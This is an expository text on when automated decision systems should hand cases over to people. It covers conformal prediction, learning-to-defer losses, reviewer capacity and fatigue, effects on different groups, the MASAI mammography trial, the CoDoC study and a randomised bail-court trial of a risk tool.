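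When an organisation cannot quantify the harm an error does, it can set a limit on errors and hand over as few cases as possible, or fix the share of cases it hands over and minimise the errors in the rest. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* lists several variants of these approaches, some with a separate limit for each class of case.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) also shows that a model needs fewer labels to learn if it can hand cases over to a person, because the developer no longer has to establish which answer is more common when the split is close. If 51% of a certain kind of post are spam, for example, a developer needs about 20,000 labels to establish with the usual certainty that the share is above half.

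Choosing cases this way depends on the model's probabilities. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studied when setting aside low-confidence cases improves the results on the rest. One test predicted film ratings and measured confidence by the number of past ratings. This worked well for viewers new to the system. For ratings made after the training data, setting aside the least certain 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but setting aside 25% raised it to 1.035, because the number of old ratings does not show whether tastes have since changed. Measuring confidence by disagreement among five models worked better, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

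Doku recommends taking cases the model has not seen, sorting them into bands by confidence, and checking whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. Among 10,000 hospital stays that a model assigned to care pathways, accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest. Confidence was a good guide to error, but the top band held only 233 stays, so a hospital that wanted that accuracy would still have to hand nearly all stays to a person.

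### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction can set the threshold with a guarantee, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The software returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, turn this into a hand-over rule. The system accepts the label if the set contains only one, and sends the case to a person if it contains several.

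Suppose the platform's model now sorts posts only into acceptable and unacceptable. To set the threshold, the platform takes 999 posts with known labels that the model was not trained on. It scores each post as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad mistake. For an error level α of 10%, it ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary, which is the 900th. If that score is 0.70, a label enters the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. The software therefore decides a post whose labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, because only one label enters the set, while a moderator decides a post at 60% and 40%, because both do.

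The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new case, Y its true label and C(X) the set. It holds if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The probability is an average over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case.

A platform sets its threshold once and then keeps it, so an unrepresentative sample of calibration posts may leave the true coverage (the share of sets that contain the right label) above or below the 90% target. The difference is typically about one percentage point with 999 calibration posts and about four with 50. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives a correction that makes the threshold strict enough for the fixed rule to reach its target with a chosen level of confidence.

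More seriously, coverage doesn't determine the number of hand-overs or the error rate among the cases that the software decides. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so every case handed over counts as covered. Of 1,000 posts, one rule might hand over 100 and decide 900, with 100 errors. Another might hand over 600 and decide 400, also with 100 errors. Both have 90% coverage, but their error rates on automated decisions are 11% and 25%. Zwart's remedy is to keep the rule unchanged while measuring these rates on a separate audit sample. If the software decides 400 audited posts and gets 12 wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%. Other methods choose the threshold to control this rate directly, and *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) discusses them for predicting court judgments.

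The guarantee can also hold when results for a rare class are poor. Since 95% of the hypothetical lender's approved loans are repaid, a rule that returned only "will repay" for every loan would have 95% coverage and miss every defaulter. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes the usual solution, a separate threshold for each class. The lender would then need enough defaulters to calibrate on, and 1,000 approved loans contain only about 50. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each kind of case without strong assumptions about the data.

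Exchangeability fails when the posts change over time. If spammers learn to imitate ordinary posts, last month's calibration posts no longer resemble this month's, and the true coverage can fall well below 90%. It also fails if the platform calibrates only on posts that its moderators happened to review.

Bary and colleagues tested their rule on two sets of images. On photographs of skin lesions, one model and the best simulated expert were each right 81% of the time, but combining the model with simulated experts raised accuracy to 90%, with 39% of the images going to the experts. On a set of everyday images with real human labels, the same kind of model scored 92% alone, the best expert 99.0%, and the combination 99.2% with about half the hand-overs. The researchers chose the error level that gave the best accuracy in a trial, so the results show that prediction sets are useful for sorting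 cases but do not test the guarantee.

### Three loans

The criteria conflict most clearly when a reviewer has time for only one case. Suppose the lender has three applications and one free officer. An error is a wrong prediction of whether the applicant would repay. For simplicity, every error costs 200 dollars and every review costs 20. A committee of five models, separate from the champion, also votes on each application.

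| Loan | Champion's estimated error | Officer's error | Committee vote | Expected gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 5–0 | −$20 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 5–0 | +$10 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 3–2 | −$20 |

Ranking cases by uncertainty puts A first. So does the simple form of Chow's rule, because it uses a fixed review cost and leaves out the reviewer's error rate. But the officer would do no better than chance on A, so the lender would pay 20 dollars for a review that doesn't improve the decision. The label might not add much information either. All five models put A's risk just above 50%, which suggests that such loans really are unpredictable, and one more outcome would barely change that estimate.

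Under the expected-benefit criterion, B goes to the officer, who reduces the chance of error by 15 percentage points, worth 30 dollars, for a review that costs 20. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule. If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best policy is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely label. A person can beat even an ideal model by knowing something missing from the model's data, such as what an employer said on the telephone. Without that information, software may also be unable to tell which cases the person would handle better. Estimating the person's error rate and learning a hand-over rule from it is a separate problem.

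If the lender chooses cases by how much models disagree, it picks C. The champion reports 90% confidence, but models trained on slightly different data reach opposite conclusions, so the 90% may come from very few similar loans. The label could correct the model for many future applicants, but to get it the lender has to make the loan and wait a year, as with its random approvals. An officer's opinion can't replace it. If the champion's error rate on similar loans turned out to be 40%, and the officer's stayed at 10%, C would also become the most valuable loan to review. Disagreement can therefore warn of errors that the model's own confidence doesn't reflect. *Removable Defects* cites a proof that, for a limited model, the best hand-over rule is a separate function rather than a threshold on the model's own confidence.

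### Handing over control during a task

A loan application can wait for an officer to review it, but in a continuing task, such as a robot packing boxes, a car driving on a motorway or a software agent booking a trip, the person takes over partway through. The situation may keep changing while they work out what is happening.

ThriftyDAgger, a method for teaching robots by example (Hoque and colleagues, 2022), hands control to a person in two situations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes these as novelty, when the robot has no example to imitate, and risk, when the task seems likely to fail. The two can occur separately, since a box of an unfamiliar shape may be harmless and a familiar object such as a glass is risky near the edge of a table. The person's corrections also become training data for the robot.

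The method rations human attention by letting the developer choose how often the robot may call for help. The software then sets its thresholds to match. If a supervisor can attend to 5% of moments, the software could set a single trigger's threshold at the value that only 5% of recent moments exceeded. With two triggers, the thresholds would have to be somewhat higher, because the triggers could together take up to 10% of the supervisor's time if they never coincided.

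A hand-over must also leave the person enough time to respond. Suppose a driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 240 metres in that time. If its sensors first detect roadworks at 150 metres, the request comes too late, and the car has to slow down by itself. The trigger must therefore predict risk at least eight seconds ahead. The developer should plan for slow drivers, because a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others. Hand-over is easier for a robot arm if it can stop and hold still.

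Software agents can usually pause too, so whether an action can be undone matters more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person always approve irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending emails, while reading files generally needs no approval. Its other criteria are the action's scope, cost and novelty, and the agent's confidence. This fits Chow's rule, since an agent that is 99% sure it should delete a database still needs approval if a wrong deletion would be more than 100 times as bad as interrupting a person to ask.

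An agent can also stop before it finishes. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) studies agents that turn medical questions into database queries. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and no answer earns 0. The agent should deliver its answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 80% when λ is 4. Stopping partway saves computation if the system would have withheld the answer anyway. But early estimates of this probability are less reliable, so the agent can stop a run that would have succeeded.

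Each question also takes up the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It counted 1 unit of attention for each optional question, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. Limiting agents to one, two or three questions per task reduced the attention used by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score, but they earned most of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of what questions had added. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced the attention used by 16%.

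The number of questions an agent asked did not reliably predict how much they helped. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. The best limit depended on how readily the simulated users volunteered information. Real users may answer less predictably than simulated ones.

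*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents involve a person when the person is better placed. An agent and a human each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On each turn, the agent could move its own figure or give the move to the human. When the human's figure was two steps closer to the exit, three capable models gave the human the first move about 80% of the time. When the agent's figure was closer or the distances were equal, they did so at most 5% of the time.

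A weaker model, Command R, solved 22% of mazes alone. It gave the human the first move 43% of the time when the human was closer, but 55% of the time when both were equally close. Averaged over all starting positions, it involved the human more often than the capable models did, so a count of hand-overs would have made it look like the better partner. All four human players were among the paper's authors. Few real tasks allow such an exact measure of who is better placed.

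The person also has to pick up the task after doing something else. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a single view in which users can inspect the task's state, revise the goal or take direct control. Users can open this view at any time, and the agent's requests for attention also lead to it, so users do not have to reconstruct the task from an interrupting message.

### Bias in labels gathered by hand-over

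Labels from hand-overs can give a misleading comparison of the champion with a challenger when the other cases have no labels. An approved loan gets a label from the borrower's repayments, whether a person or a model approved it, but a post on the platform gets a label only if a moderator reviews it. If the champion is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 posts and moderators label exactly those, the comparison leaves out the other 9,000.

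| Posts | Number | Champion's errors | Challenger's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, labelled | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| Confident, unlabelled | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 450 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 580 (5.8%) | 750 (7.5%) |

The platform sees only the top row, where the challenger looks clearly better, so it may promote the worse model. The comparison is unfair because it covers only posts where the champion had low confidence. The champion is weak on these posts, so a challenger with different weaknesses will tend to look good on them.

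The model's answer matters least on the posts handed to moderators, because moderators decide them anyway. If the platform promoted the challenger and kept handing over the same posts, the errors that reached users would rise from 180 to 450. In practice the challenger would be uncertain about different posts, so a full comparison has to apply each model's own hand-over rule.

The same gap can introduce errors into training. If the champion gives posts containing a new kind of scam a 99% probability of being acceptable, no moderator sees them, and the next model learns the same mistake. Collecting more labels on uncertain posts will not correct it.

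The remedy is to have moderators label a random sample of the confident posts too. A 5% sample of the 9,000 is 450 posts, which should include about 9 champion errors and 22 or 23 challenger errors. Each of these posts then counts as 20 and each uncertain post as one, the same weighting the lender used for its random approvals. On average, this gives the true totals of 580 champion errors and 750 challenger errors.

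A 5% audit may still be too small to show which model makes fewer errors. If the two models never make an error on the same post, the estimated difference of 170 errors has a standard error of about 110. A 10% audit reduces the standard error to about 75, which is just low enough to distinguish the models. A platform that cannot review so many posts at once can combine several months of smaller audits.

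Instead of using a sharp threshold, the platform could also select posts for review with a probability that rises with the model's uncertainty but is never zero. It would record that probability with each label so that the labels can be weighted later. Weighting cannot correct for a strict cut-off afterwards, just as it cannot correct for the lender's refusals. The platform should also keep some audited posts out of both training and threshold-setting, so that they remain a fresh test.

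## Comparing the model with the person who would take over

In the example of the three loans, the lender knew how often its officer would be wrong about each one. A real lender has to estimate this from past cases. It needs the estimate because a hand-over helps only if the officer does better than the model, and by enough to pay for the review. The lender should hand over a case when

P(model wrong) − P(person wrong) > cost of review / cost of an error

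If a review costs 20 dollars and an error costs 200, handing a case to an officer saves money on average only when the officer's chance of error is more than 10 percentage points below the model's. This rule accounts for the officer's errors, which the simple form of Chow's rule does not.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a developer trains the hand-over rule on records that contain each case's data, the person's answer and the true label. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the original formulation to Madras and colleagues in 2018. The system has two parts: a classifier, which predicts the label, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person answers. The developer wants the pair to make as few mistakes as possible, so the quantity to minimise is the average of

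deferral loss = (1 − r) × 1[model wrong] + r × 1[person wrong]

Here r is 1 if the rejector hands the case over and 0 if it does not, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A developer can include the cost of review by adding it to the second term.

Training the model and the rejector together allows a division of labour. If moderators rarely misjudge harassment, a small model can be good at detecting spam but poor at detecting harassment without making the combined system less accurate. The developer can also leave an existing model as it is and train only the rejector, which suits a bank that buys its model from a supplier. Either way, the rejector is fitted to one particular model. If the lender promotes a challenger but keeps the old rejector, officers will keep receiving the cases on which the old champion was weak.

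The deferral loss is hard to minimise because it counts mistakes. Developers usually train a model by changing its weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. But the count can change only when a case gets a different prediction or a different decision-maker. A slight change in the weights usually causes neither, so developers can't tell from the count which way to adjust them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that minimising this loss directly is computationally intractable for most kinds of model.

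Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag derived the first consistent one for this problem in 2020. It treats "hand over" as one more label. The system divides a total of 1 between the ordinary labels and this extra one, and the loss for a case with true label y is

surrogate loss = −log p(y) − 1[person right] × log p(hand over)

The first term rewards a high share for the true label. The second rewards a high share for handing over, but only on cases the person got right. The average loss is lowest when each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + h and the share for handing over is h / (1 + h), where h is the person's chance of being right.

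Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of post are unacceptable and moderators judge 90% of such posts correctly. The best shares are 0.37 for unacceptable (0.7 / 1.9), 0.16 for acceptable and 0.47 for handing over. The system picks the option with the largest share, so a moderator decides. If moderators were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would decide. Both choices are right, because the model would be correct 70% of the time, which is less than 90% but more than 60%.

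### What a consistent loss guarantees

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it also minimises the deferral loss. This guarantee assumes that the developer can choose any function, but real developers limit themselves to one kind of model, such as logistic regression. Mao and colleagues describe a further property, realizable consistency. If some model and rejector of the chosen kind would together make no mistakes, minimising the surrogate must find such a pair. Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that the early surrogates lack this property. Later work found losses with both properties for a single expert, and Mao and colleagues extended the results to several experts, both when the model is trained with the rejector and when it is fixed.

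Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a bound for a standard surrogate that chooses among fixed experts, one of which can be the model:

excess deferral loss ≤ 2√(C × excess surrogate loss)

C is the largest possible cost of a decision. If C is 1 and training gets within 0.0001 of the lowest possible surrogate loss, the decisions cost at most 0.02 more than the best possible ones. To halve this bound, the developer has to reduce the 0.0001 gap to a quarter of its size.

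A reasonable-looking loss can fail this test. Montreuil and colleagues consider a system that chooses an expert and decides whether to buy extra information for that expert. The first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive. The second expert's expected cost is 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without the information. One natural surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. With exponential losses, it scores each expert by 2√(cost without × cost with), which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore selects the second expert, however much data it is trained on, because the first expert's score includes the cost of information that the system did not need to buy.

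Consistency also does not show how much data a method needs. Montreuil and colleagues cite recent findings that consistent losses for learning to defer can still underfit, meaning the trained system misses patterns in its own training data.

### When a person can beat an ideal model

Suppose an ideal model calculates the exact probability of repayment for every application, given the facts in the file. For one kind of application that probability is 70%, so the model predicts repayment and is right 70% of the time. An officer who sees only the same file can do no better. If she predicts repayment for a share s of these applications, she is right with probability 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is never more than 0.7. To do better, she needs information from outside the file, such as what the applicant's employer says by telephone.

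Real models are not ideal, so an officer may beat the champion by reading the same file more skilfully. A better challenger could remove that advantage, but it could not replace the telephone call unless someone recorded the answer as data.

The rejector has to estimate how likely the person is to be right, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove how finely calibrated that estimate must be. It must separate the cases in which the person is better from those in which the model is, but it need not be exact for every case. Suppose the model is right on 85% of 1,000 applications, whether the employer is local or foreign. The officer is right on 95% of the 500 with local employers and 65% of the 500 with foreign ones, or 80% overall. A rejector that estimates 80% for every application is calibrated on average, but it never hands anything over, and the model makes 150 errors. A rejector that distinguishes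 the two kinds of employer hands the applications with local employers to the officer, which leaves 100 errors, 25 by the officer and 75 by the model.

The software can learn this distinction if the file contains the employer's country. If the officer's success depends instead on whether the employer answers the telephone, nothing in the file can predict that, and the 50 extra errors remain however much data the lender collects. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the more specialised the person's knowledge is, the more information the rejector needs about it, until the rejector could nearly do the person's job.

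The rejector's task is easier if it receives the model's confidence as an input, because it then has to learn only about the person. Many published systems omit this input.

An organisation can avoid the choice by combining the person's judgement with the model's prediction in every case. The person's private information then causes no difficulty, but the organisation pays for a human review each time. Combining can also count the same evidence twice. If the ideal model gives a 70% chance of repayment and an officer who is right 80% of the time agrees, a standard formula that treats the two as independent raises the estimate to 90%. But if the officer read the same file, her agreement adds nothing and the true figure is still 70%. In an experiment with image labels from 145 people, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination.

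### Limited capacity

These rules treat each case separately, but every hand-over takes reviewers' time from the others. Suppose moderators can review 500 posts a day carefully, with an error rate of 5%. On the 500 posts where the model is weakest, its error rate is 25%, so handing them over prevents 100 errors. On the next 500 posts, the model's error rate is 15%. If the platform hands these over too, the moderators have to hurry, and their error rate rises to 12% on all 1,000. Total errors on the 1,000 posts then rise from 100 to 120.

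| Posts | Model's errors | Moderators' errors when hurried | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 125 | 60 | 65 |
| Next 500 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 |

Even hurried moderators make fewer errors than the model on every kind of post, so a rule applied to each post separately would hand over all 1,000. But handing over the second 500 prevents 15 errors in that batch and causes 35 more in the first. If the moderators' error rate rose steadily from 5% at 500 posts to 12% at 1,000, it would be best to hand over about 607, though this would prevent fewer than two more errors than handing over 500.

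The platform can set a daily limit on hand-overs, rank the posts by how much a moderator would improve on the model, and hand over those at the top of the list. A fixed threshold is riskier because it sends moderators more posts on busy days, when they have the least time for each. The platform also needs to measure the moderators' error rate at the planned workload. If it measures the rate in a quiet trial and then doubles the number of posts, it will overestimate the benefit of handing them over.

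### Fatigue and changes over time

A person's error rate can also change during a single day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In an ordinary image-labelling dataset, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

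They trained two kinds of rejector that allow for such changes. One learns a separate hand-over rule for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the person's latest observed answer was right. They compared both with a standard rejector that ignores time, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real image labellers. The recurrent version raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first labeller, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The version with separate rules did about equally well.

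The researchers then replayed 200 real answers from each labeller. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. On chest X-rays the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. When the recurrent version received no feedback on the person's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable that hands over fewer cases late in a shift. Feedback was more useful when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

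Feedback is available only for cases that the person handles. If the software stops handing cases to a moderator because she seems tired, it cannot detect when she has recovered. Occasional hand-overs would reveal this, much as random approvals show a lender how applicants it would otherwise have refused repay their loans. When a loan's outcome takes a year to emerge, it comes too late to help detect a loan officer's fatigue on the day. The lender could instead mix in old applications with known outcomes and check her answers at once. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for hand-over decisions.

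### The cost of collecting experts' answers

Training a rejector for several people normally requires each person's answer on every training case. If the lender has 10,000 past applications and five officers, and each review costs 20 dollars, collecting the answers costs a million dollars up front.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by asking at most one expert about each case. The true labels are already known. For each case, the software picks one expert at random and estimates how much the hand-over rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. The greater the disagreement, the more likely the software is to ask. It then weights the answers the same way the lender weighted its random approvals.

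On ten public datasets, this method was about as accurate as asking every expert about every case. It used roughly 35–40% as many answers on tasks with two experts, and under 30% on tasks with more. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which with 26 experts already cuts the number of answers to below 4%. Each simulated expert was always right about one class and guessed at random on the others. Real officers' strengths overlap more, so a lender would probably need more answers to tell them apart.

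Collecting only some of the answers makes the estimates noisier. Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using one reference expert whose result is known for every record. Suppose the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, and a more expensive option is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The expensive option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The few expensive answers are needed only to estimate the 10% and the 60%, while every record helps to estimate how often the reference is wrong.

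### Effects on different groups

Hand-over can reduce errors in every group and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its officers are wrong 5% of the time. The model's confidence is a good guide to its errors in group A but not in group B, which has fewer past loans in the data. The lender hands over the 200 cases with the lowest model confidence from each group.

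| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on the 200 least confident cases | 60 | 30 |
| Model's errors on the other 800 cases | 40 | 120 |
| Total without hand-over | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| Total with hand-over | 50 (5%) | 130 (13%) |

Both groups' error rates fall, but the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 8. If the officers had time for 1,200 reviews and the rejector could detect where the model does worse than the officers, it could hand over all of group B and the 200 uncertain cases from group A. Both error rates would then be 5%.

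Officers may also be less accurate with one group, for example because they are unfamiliar with its documents. If they were wrong about 20% of group B's applicants, the original hand-over would raise that group's errors from 150 to 160. A rule that estimates the officers' errors separately for each group could avoid this, if the lender is allowed to use the relevant data. According to Mou and colleagues, the original 2018 formulation of learning to defer showed that a rule that allows for an expert's strengths and biases can be both more accurate and fairer than one that ignores them. This does not show what happens in a typical organisation. The lender has to compare error rates by group before and after hand-over, and should also compare waiting times, because a group with more hand-overs will wait longer for decisions.

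### The MASAI trial

The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI, a breast-cancer screening trial in Sweden. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists would read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

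The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A person still read every scan, so the trial tested which scans should get a second reader. It also used a fixed risk threshold and did not estimate where radiologists do better than the AI.

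In January 2026, after a two-year follow-up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines both sets of results with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

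| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and the screening found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, so the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, despite the words "fewer missed cancer cases" in the heading of Lund University's announcement.

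Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The improvement was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is some evidence against a widening gap between those groups. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so part of the higher sensitivity could come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

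The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more, and radiologists could see the risk scores, which may have helped them find more cancers. Other programmes might get different results, because the trial involved sixteen radiologists at four sites in one region, using one manufacturer's X-ray machines.

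### The CoDoC study

CoDoC, developed at Google and Google DeepMind, comes closer to learning to defer, but the evidence for it comes from a retrospective analysis. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. The system works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it. It uses the model's confidence scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses from past cases to estimate at which scores the clinicians were more often right than the model. It then hands cases with those scores to clinicians.

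Because few scans show cancer, searching for the best thresholds gives unreliable results. The part of the British data used to fit the rule had only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, and many thresholds could fit so few cancers equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one clear range of scores for hand-over.

The researchers tested the rule on stored scans of 25,856 British women from 2012 to 2015, using the radiologists' original decisions. Two radiologists, with a third for disagreements, had found 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of healthy women. At one setting, CoDoC with the same radiologists would have found 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, with 66% less work for them. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false alarms, although these rounded percentages imply a fall of about a fifth. At a more sensitive setting, CoDoC would have found 71.0%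 of cancers but cleared only 95.1% of healthy women.

On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, the researchers found that no hand-over rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results. The score did not separate the cases in which clinicians were better from the rest, a limit that Nalisnick and colleagues later described in theory.

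Unlike MASAI, this design would leave many scans without any human reader, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The analysis also assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions under the new system. They made their original decisions while reading every scan, and most of those scans came from healthy women. A live trial would have to measure their error rate when they read a third as many scans, chosen because the AI is less reliable on them.

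## Overrides by staff and by users

An override is a person's decision to set aside a model's output, whereas hand-over rules determine in advance which cases go to a person. Some people, such as bail judges, see a model's recommendation but make the final decision in every case, so any decision they make against the recommendation is an override.

### Kinds of override

A loan officer can override the champion by approving an application it would refuse (a lenient override) or refusing one it would approve (a harsh override). Lenders often call these low-side and high-side overrides, respectively, because a low score means high risk on most scorecards.

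The direction of an override determines what the lender can learn from it. Suppose the hypothetical lender's officers approve 100 applications to which the champion gives a 15% chance of default. If the champion is right, about 15 will default and the lender will lose 5,000 dollars. If only 8 default, the lender will earn 2,000 dollars, and a result that low would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the champion were right. If the officers instead refuse 100 applications that the champion would approve, the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem), so it can hardly ever show that a harsh override was a mistake. A manager can blame an officer for a default but not for refusing a good borrower. To check harsh overrides, the lender could approve a random tenth of these applications anyway, excluding suspected fraud.

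Clinicians override a model when they dismiss an alert, such as a warning that a patient is developing sepsis. These overrides are easier to check than decisions to act on an alert. After a dismissal, the patient's condition soon shows whether the doctor was right, whereas treatment may prevent the deterioration and make a correct alert look like a false alarm.

Users can undo a single output, for example by moving a message out of the spam folder. They can also opt out of automation, or return to an earlier model if the company still offers one. Either choice sets aside all of the model's future outputs, so the company cannot tell from it which output was wrong. Asking the company to change a decision is an appeal rather than an override.

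### Three premises about safety

The argument that overrides make automated decisions safer has three premises: the person can recognise the model's errors, intervenes mainly when the model is wrong, and has the time and authority to do so.

Intervening in the right cases is hard because a good model makes few errors. Suppose the champion is wrong about 80 of 1,000 applications. An officer who notices half of these errors corrects 40. If she also overrides 5% of the 920 correct decisions, she adds 46 new errors, and the total rises to 86, even though she is ten times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. When there are two possible decisions and all errors cost the same, overrides help only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. When costs differ, the lender has to compare the cost of the errors rather than their number. Its harsh overrides save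 money if more than 10% of the people refused would have defaulted.

### A randomised trial in a bail court

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first field trial of such a tool in a criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or cash bail. Court staff calculated the recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

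Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial.

| | Judge not shown the PSA | Judge shown the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In the trial, judges agreed with the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when they had not seen it. Showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement among judges who saw it would have happened anyway. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70% as the rate at which judges who were given the tool followed it.

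To find out whether the tool reduced errors, the researchers had to allow for the missing labels of defendants who got cash bail. Random assignment provides a way round this. The judge makes an error by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, or cash bail to someone who would have behaved. The number of errors is therefore

errors = A + (G − B)

A is the number of defendants who are given a signature bond and offend, B is the number who are given one and behave, and G is the number of all defendants who would behave if given one. G is unknown, but as a share of defendants it is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels in a comparison of the two.

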